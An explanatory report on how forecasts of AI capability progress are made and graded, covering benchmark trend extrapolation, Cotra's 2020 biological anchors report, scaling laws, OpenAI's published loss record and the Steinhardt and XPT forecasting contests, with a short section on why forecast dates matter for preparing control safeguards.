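# How reliable forecasts of AI capability progress are, and what their errors imply for control

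## How AI progress is forecast and how forecasts are graded

AI capability forecasts are dated predictions about what AI systems will be able to do. A forecast is usually about a test score (the best system will solve 32% of a set of hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026) or an event (machines will outperform people at every task by some stated year). Academics, AI companies, government advisers and hobbyists make them. Other people rely on them when they invest, draft laws or decide how soon a safeguard has to be ready.

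Most AI forecasts that can be checked concern benchmarks, though some concern company revenues or particular achievements. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems, so a forecast of a score can be checked on a known date and found to be too high, too low or right. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, have not come due. Nobody therefore has a track record on AGI, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction. They add that skill at forecasting short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI.

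### Four ways to make a forecast

The simplest method is to measure something repeatedly, fit a line and extend it. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (counted in FLOP), has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extends a similar line for the length of tasks that models can complete. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and extended that trend three years ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

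Extending a trend assumes that whatever caused past progress will keep producing it at the same rate. A trend line contains no information about those causes, so it can't be used to predict when they will change. Ho and colleagues repeated their extrapolation using only data from before September 2024, a cut-off they deliberately chose as close to a worst case. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, arrived after the cut-off, but the extrapolation was only slightly too low for the following year.

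To forecast a capability from computing power, forecasters estimate how much training compute it requires, project chip prices, budgets and gains from better algorithms, and find the year when enough compute will be available. Because better algorithms achieve more with the same compute, forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic gains. The method assumes that the requirement is knowable and that enough compute will produce the capability. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, a common stand-in for the requirement, differ by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by about four years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, but by 25 years if it doubles only every two and a half years.

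Forecasts can also draw on people's judgment, through surveys of AI researchers, platforms such as Metaculus that pool estimates from anyone who signs up, prediction markets where people bet, and panels that recruit superforecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on world events. AI systems can make forecasts too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one whose accuracy on one standard set of questions was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

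Pooling forecasts works best when individual errors point in different directions and cancel out. If everyone reads the same sources and makes the same mistake, averaging doesn't remove it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives. Forecasts can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The second question also covers deployment in the economy, which accounts for some of the gap but seems unlikely to explain all 69 years.

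The last method is to write a scenario, a story with dated events. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research. The steps in a scenario are meant to follow from one another, and each extra step makes the whole less likely. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of following from the one before have only a 35% chance of all happening. Some part of a detailed scenario will almost certainly fail, so a fair grader assesses each prediction separately and also checks whether events are running faster or slower than the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* does this for the group's own scenario.

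Scenarios are also easy to misgrade. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that *AI 2027* was a modal forecast, meaning it followed the course of events its writers thought most likely. The median date is usually later than the modal one, because a delay can last for decades while a speed-up can save only the time remaining. Grading a modal scenario as if it were a median forecast therefore tends to make its writers look too optimistic.

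Most forecasts combine methods. Survey respondents extend trend lines in their heads, and scenario writers borrow from compute models. Because the methods overlap, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

### Medians, intervals and the Brier score

A forecaster's median is the value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A survey's median forecast is usually the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. Neither median shows how unsure people are, so forecasters give intervals. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value.

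Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time, and events they give a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which 421 people forecast end-of-2025 outcomes about a year ahead. Between 111 and 149 of them gave valid 80% intervals on each question. Of these intervals, 87% contained the actual score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, but only 57.7% contained the actual combined revenue of three AI companies.

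Seven questions are few for judging how well calibrated these forecasters were. A hundred intervals on one question are not a hundred independent tests, because the same surprise can affect them all, as it did when revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. The results are therefore weak evidence that the forecasters were slightly too cautious about software and far too confident about revenue.

Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone with a picnic to plan. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which also rewards forecasts that separate the days. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, let $p$ be the stated probability of yes, and let $o$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. The score over $N$ questions is

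$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2 .$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p=q$, so the rule rewards honest forecasts. Statisticians call any rule with this property proper, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) lists the Brier score among several proper rules.

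The table uses three questions from the 2025 survey as an example. OpenAI rates its models for several kinds of danger, and the survey asked whether the company would raise each rating during the year. The cautious forecaster's probabilities are the survey's medians, and the bold forecaster's are invented.

| Rating | Raised? | Cautious forecaster | Penalty | Bold forecaster | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
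| Cybersecurity | Yes | 60% | 0.160 | 90% | 0.010 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | 30% | 0.490 | 10% | 0.810 |
| Model autonomy | Yes | 65% | 0.123 | 90% | 0.010 |
| Brier score | | | 0.258 | | 0.277 |

The bold forecaster came closer than the other on two of the three questions but scored worse overall, because squaring the errors makes a confident miss count heavily. Both scored worse than someone who said 50% on every question.

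These scores don't show who is the better forecaster. If the bold forecaster had said 20% instead of 10% on the middle question, their score would have been 0.220 and the order would have flipped. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), chance alone can move the difference between two people's scores by up to about the typical gap between their probabilities divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here the typical gap is 0.25 and there are three questions, so chance could produce a difference of roughly 0.15, far more than the observed 0.02. Even over 100 questions, two people whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1 need a score difference of more than 0.02 before skill becomes the likely explanation.

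### Three ways to state an error

Most graded AI forecasts predict a score on a given date. There are at least three ways to measure the error, and which of two misses is worse can depend on the measure used.

The survey's median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, was 62% at the end of 2025. The outcome was 82%, so the forecast was 20 points too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the best system would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. The AI Futures Project reports that the best score was 74.5%, so that forecast was about 10 points too high.

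Measured in time, the order reverses. The Cybench score stood at 35% when the survey began. If it climbed evenly through the year it passed 62% in late July, about five months ahead of the forecast. The SWE-bench score had still only reached 80.9% at the end of December, so the scenario's 85% was already more than six months late and getting later. (An early arrival has a definite size. A forecast that has not yet come true has only a minimum error, which is awkward for anyone who wants to average the two.)

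A grader can also check how much probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On Cybench, 70% of the survey's 80% intervals contained the actual score, so most people who gave a range had allowed for a result that high. Respondents also predicted what share of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem. The median answer was 2% and the outcome was about 0.6%, a miss of less than 1.5 percentage points, but only 73% of the intervals contained the outcome. Relative to what people had considered plausible, the two misses were about the same size.

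Even within one measure, the size of a forecast's error can depend on which part of the forecast the grader checks. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so the 2026 forecast was 62 points too low. AI passed 32% at least a year early and came within three points of the 2030 figure more than three years early.

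### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

Points mislead partly because scores don't rise in a straight line. When a benchmark is far too hard, better models still score near zero. As models come within reach of the tasks the score climbs quickly, and near the top it flattens again because little is left to solve. Ho and colleagues write this as

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

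where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha$ depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The function $\sigma$ is the S-curve, or sigmoid.

Inverting the formula lets us measure progress in capability instead of score points. The quantity $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the score, rises linearly with $C$. Going from 2% to 4% raises it by 0.71, nearly as much as going from 10% to 20%, which raises it by 0.81. Going from 10% to 12% raises it by only 0.20. A model that moves from 2% to 4% has improved about as much as one that moves from 50% to 67%, although the first change is barely visible on a chart of scores.

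Suppose capability improves by a constant amount every few months, enough to double the ratio of solved to unsolved problems each time. Starting from 2%, the scores would be 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91 and 95%. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the first two readings, 2% and 4%, will predict 14% for the seventh reading, which is 57%. The forecast is 43 points too low even though capability did not accelerate. Todd gives this mistake as one reason for underestimating future progress in early 2025.

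The correction can introduce errors of its own. On a benchmark of 300 problems, 2% is six right answers and 4% is twelve, so a few lucky guesses look like a large improvement. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores are on the flat bottom of the curve. The top and bottom of the curve also vary between benchmarks. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions lower the ceiling below 100%. When the best systems all score near that ceiling, the benchmark is saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish them. The formula also assumes that one number can capture everything a model can do, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on software and worse on a test involving images.

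### Control, and why the date matters

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer set, correct or stop what an AI system does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that such definitions don't explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control has levels, so a company can lose control of one task but keep control of the business. Control is also relative to a particular person or group, so an event that takes control away from one group may not affect another group's control.

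The date a forecast gives matters to anyone who needs time to prepare. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the moment a safeguard must be working. Sarma and colleagues argue that security safeguards must be working early, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, before anyone sells access to it. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs have been measured, but the laws and budgets behind it take years to put in place.

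Preparing too soon also has drawbacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Some preparation, such as having staff who can test AI systems competently, is worthwhile whenever the capability arrives. For other preparation, the damage from a wrong forecast depends on how much spare time the plan allows. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and a capability forecast to arrive in 36 months arrives in 24. A developer who starts building the safeguard immediately finishes six months before the capability arrives, but one who plans to finish on the forecast date has a dangerous system without a safeguard for a year.

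## The 2020 biological anchors report and forecasts from computing power

The best-known forecast built on computing power is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Cotra estimated when someone could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and her median estimate was around 2050. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of its premises had held up but its conclusion was about twenty years too late.

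### From a brain to a date

Nobody in 2020 knew how much training compute such a system would need, so Cotra borrowed estimates from biology. One of these anchors is a human childhood. A brain performs perhaps $10^{15}$ operations a second and takes about $10^9$ seconds, or thirty years, to mature, which comes to $10^{24}$ FLOP. Another is all the computation in every animal's nervous system over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Cotra put this at about $10^{41}$ FLOP. (Alexander's review gives $10^{45}$, but $10^{25}$ operations a second for a billion years is much closer to $10^{41}$.)

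Between these extremes, Cotra estimated how much training an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain would need. The amount depends on how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. If feedback takes a day instead of a second, each training example takes 86,400 times as much compute, so Cotra repeated the calculation for short, medium and long tasks. For another anchor, Cotra based the number of adjustable values in the network on the amount of information in the human genome.

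The anchors therefore spanned 17 orders of magnitude. Cotra averaged them, giving most of the weight to the brain-sized networks and leaving some probability that none of the anchors was right. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Alexander describes the remaining gap as about twelve orders of magnitude.

Turning a gap into a date takes one division. If effective compute multiplies by $r$ every year, a gap of $G$ orders of magnitude closes in

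$$T=\frac{G}{\log_{10} r}$$

years. Growth of 5.6 times a year is 0.75 orders, and at that rate twelve orders take 16 years. At 1.1 orders a year, or 12.6 times, they take about 11.

Cotra's figures for spending, the price of compute and better algorithms together implied growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. At that constant rate, the gap would close in just under 22 years, in 2042. Cotra's median was later partly because the projected growth slowed. Cotra projected that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double only every two years, until it hit a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

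### The input that was wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what companies planned to build. Alexander applies the results to Cotra's report as well. In the table, the forecasters' figure for training compute follows from their other two figures.

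| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Years to close twelve orders | 21.6 | 11.7 |

Alexander blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, and the arithmetic supports this. That error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in growth on a logarithmic scale. If Cotra had corrected only this input, her forecast would have had effective compute growing by a factor of 8.3 a year and taking 13 years to increase by twelve orders of magnitude. Crox put all of Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

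Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that doesn't exist yet. This adjustment explains about a third of the error, and the choice of AlexNet explains the rest. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged the weakness, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

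Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so Alexander's "twenty years" is the difference between a forecast made in 2020 and what forecasters expected in 2026. Only the growth rates have been tested against what actually happened.

### How fast algorithms improve

The corrected figure of 3 times a year is also less certain than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 3 times.

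These numbers are close but don't all measure the same thing. Epoch's measures the efficiency of training a model, while Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of running models on benchmarks and divided out the falling price of hardware. There is no obvious reason for training and running to become more efficient at the same speed, so the agreement among the numbers is weaker confirmation than three matching measurements of one quantity would be.

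A direct experiment gives a lower estimate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the published training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. Since the gains were mostly independent, they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. But these runs used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than GPT-3, and the recipes excluded whatever companies keep secret.

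The gains from better algorithms probably depend a lot on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a new network design saves about 10% of the compute at $10^{20}$ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$ FLOP. If much of the progress is like this, small experiments understate what the leading companies gain, and some of the gain credited to algorithms appears only because compute keeps growing. A forecaster who multiplies the two growth rates as if they were independent will then overestimate progress if compute growth slows.

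### What the early critics got right

Many critics thought the anchors were too strange to support a forecast. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that the estimate would barely change if Cotra had kept only the anchor for a brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours to days. The childhood anchor was clearly not enough compute, since the largest training runs had passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2022. The middle of the range remains untested, but an error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate. The anchors would have had to be wrong by nearly five orders of magnitude to throw the date off as much as the figure for algorithms did.

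Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about AI's risks, rejected the approach. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that transformative AI would come before 2050 regardless, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the reasoning about dates was sound but that no new paradigm has appeared. Whether one has appeared depends on how reasoning models are classified. Alexander counts them as a kink in the trend and notes that Cotra's model didn't measure the compute they spend on each answer.

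The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. That assumption mattered less than expected because so much of the progress came from algorithms and spending. Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

In hindsight, the most useful criticism seems to have come from Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. With two more years of data, Hobbhahn predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn also objected that the model used single values for its growth rates where it needed ranges. Cotra had spread the computing requirement over 17 orders of magnitude but fixed the rates that determined how soon it would be met. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early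 as the 2026 median. If algorithmic progress had ranged from 1.3 to 3 times a year, the time to close the gap would have ranged from 22 years to 13, even with the anchors unchanged.

### Projecting training compute

Cotra and Davidson came much closer on physical compute, which is easier to forecast. Data centres take years to plan and build, so forecasters can see much of the next few years' supply in advance. Sarma and colleagues argue similarly that compute trends are more reliable than most inputs to AGI forecasts because they follow from hardware economics and from investment that companies have already committed.

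Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute in two ways. If the developer discloses the model's size and the amount of training text, Epoch uses a rule of thumb of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (adjustable value) per token (word or piece of a word). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives $6\times(1.75\times10^{11})\times(3\times10^{11})\approx 3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Otherwise, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the fraction of the chips' capacity that the run used. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute for leading models over time.

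GPT-4 allows a rough check of the trend in training compute. Epoch estimates that the model, released in March 2023, took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Three years of growth from there would give about $10^{27}$ FLOP in spring 2026 at 3.6 times a year, or $2\times10^{27}$ at 4.5 times a year. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the company had trained it with around $10^{27}$ FLOP. The trend therefore seems to have held, but the evidence is weak because Greenblatt worked from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and the leading companies no longer publish the figures needed to check his guess.

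Forecasters have also predicted what would eventually stop the growth. A forum comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projected that the trend would continue until 2026, when AI companies were due to complete their first one-gigawatt data centre campuses, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene. A gigawatt can power roughly half a million Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would perform about $4\times10^{27}$ operations in a hundred days, so one campus could comfortably handle the largest run in the rough check.

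In 2024 Epoch AI projected that training runs of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electric power as the tightest limit and chip production the next. Reaching that from $10^{27}$ FLOP in spring 2026 would require growth by a factor of a little over three each year. It is too early to check this projection. Cotra's spending ceiling has not been tested either, since no training run has cost close to 1% of US GDP. None of the predicted physical limits had clearly broken the trend by late 2026, but this is weak evidence about the years in which forecasters expected them to matter most.

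### Scaling laws and OpenAI's loss record

More compute would be a poor basis for forecasting if nobody knew what it bought. Scaling laws supply part of the answer. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the result is a base model. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute $C$ increases. A common form is

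$$L(C)=L_\infty+aC^{-b},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the part that no amount of compute can remove. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent $b$ of about 0.05, at which ten times as much compute removes roughly 11% of the remaining loss. If compute grows by a constant factor every year, each year removes the same percentage of a shrinking amount, and a graph of loss against time should gradually flatten.

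OpenAI's loss did the opposite in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal record and proposed perplexity as a measure for shared safety standards. (Log-perplexity is another name for the loss $L$, since perplexity is $e^{L}$.) The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, who now works at METR, analysed the figures with two colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The line they fitted falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

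The size of that ratio depends heavily on what happened before the break. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This drop of 0.08 within a few months is about as large as the fitted line's entire drop from 2022 to 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were almost three years apart. Before the break, then, loss fell once and stayed nearly flat rather than declining steadily. METR's ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the line, according to Techkoll's Swedish news summary, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

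Some of the plateau may not be real. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each one harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

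If the break is real, AI-assisted research may have caused it, but there is a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company caught up in a few months by applying its backlog of ideas and using compute it already had. Anthropic's record fits this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

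Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. That seems right about 2026, but anyone who had looked only at the loss at the end of 2025 would reasonably have concluded the opposite, and would have missed most of the progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models attempt tasks and are rewarded for good results. Cotra's model did not account separately for such gains, so Yudkowsky's objection looks somewhat stronger than Alexander allows.

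In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the size of such gains for downloadable reasoning models. Among models whose base versions predict text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise about half as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

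Loss can also fall without a matching change in measured capability. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break to match the fall in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that this may change benchmark scores while the loss barely moves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is a narrower task than forecasting what the finished model can do.

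Even the date when models will reach a given loss depends on which past trend a forecaster extends. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing its groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the pace since February 2026, but nearly three years at the 2022–2025 pace. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up, the average pace since GPT-4 is probably a better guide. The loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years over that period, and at that rate it would reach 0.70 roughly 17 months after 0.76.

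## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores, 2021 to 2025

In a forecasting contest, the organisers ask many people the same dated questions, let them use any method, and grade the answers when the dates arrive. Contests therefore test people's overall judgment, including hunches that nobody has turned into a trend line or a compute model. Organisers can also compare different kinds of forecaster on the same question.

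### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave probability distributions as well as best guesses, so Steinhardt could check how likely they had considered each outcome.

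MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos. The fourth benchmark tests whether a system can still classify small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection after someone has altered them to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
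|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell far outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The MATH record was 6.9% when the forecasters answered. Even after correcting for the S-curve by using log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, the MATH score rose nearly four times as much as they had expected. They had predicted 52% for June 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast.

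The size of the miss was also partly a coincidence. Google published the record score, from a mathematical language model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. Until then the record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been six points too high. When a record moves in jumps, the score on a single day is a noisy test of forecasters' judgment. But the forecasters had predicted only 21% for June 2023, so if Minerva had come out slightly later, their forecast for the following year would still have been too low.

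Low pay and clumsy software probably don't explain much of the forecasters' errors. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety used software without that limit, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50% even in 2026.

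Forecasters could have learned from earlier benchmarks that scores on a new test can rise quickly. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. A low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence that it is hard, because few people have tried to do well on it. MATH had hardly any trend to extend in 2021, so the forecasters should have given much wider intervals.

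Progress on the altered pictures was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because resisting deliberate deception is a safety property, while the other three benchmarks measure capability. Only one of the four benchmarks measured safety, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) grades the second round, in which Steinhardt also competed. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast the record scores as of June 2023, which turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These outcomes were near the middle of Steinhardt's distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles, and Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's reasoning. They did well on MATH but not on MMLU, where their median had been 72.5% in July and the outcome was again far outside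 their final distribution.

This is an unusually clean comparison, since the groups answered the same questions at nearly the same time. It still rests on two questions. One Hypermind participant thought the platform's traders knew less about AI, and suspected that showing them the current score pulled their guesses down. The same participant had sat out the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. (Anyone less scrupulous would have looked like a brilliant forecaster.)

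Steinhardt had also listed possible sources of gains on MATH, including larger models, more training data and better prompting, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19. Steinhardt attributes roughly 11 points to GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and 8 to training it on worked solutions. The list omitted the fact that larger models are usually also trained on more general text, but most of the reasoning was right, which is better evidence of understanding than two good scores alone.

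By this point the record on MATH had also passed the original Hypermind forecasts for 2024 and 2025, which were 31% and 52%. A record can't go down, so both forecasts were already certain to be too low. A forecast of a record can be proved too low years before its deadline but can't be proved too high until the deadline, so anyone who grades a contest partway through will tend to find underestimates.

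### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited both AI experts and skilled forecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022. Steinhardt's contests weren't designed to separate knowledge of AI from general forecasting skill. About half of the XPT's 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. They stopped updating their answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

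By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
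|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that assumes the four questions are independent. All four depend on how fast language models improve, and someone who underestimated that would miss them together, so the four questions probably provide closer to one or two questions' worth of evidence. The experts' record isn't impressive either, since they gave every outcome less than a 50% chance.

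The superforecasters started especially poorly on MATH. In the first stage, their 95th percentile forecast was 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt notes that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had already heard about Minerva. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4 seems to have cost about $60 million, though that figure is very uncertain.

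Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

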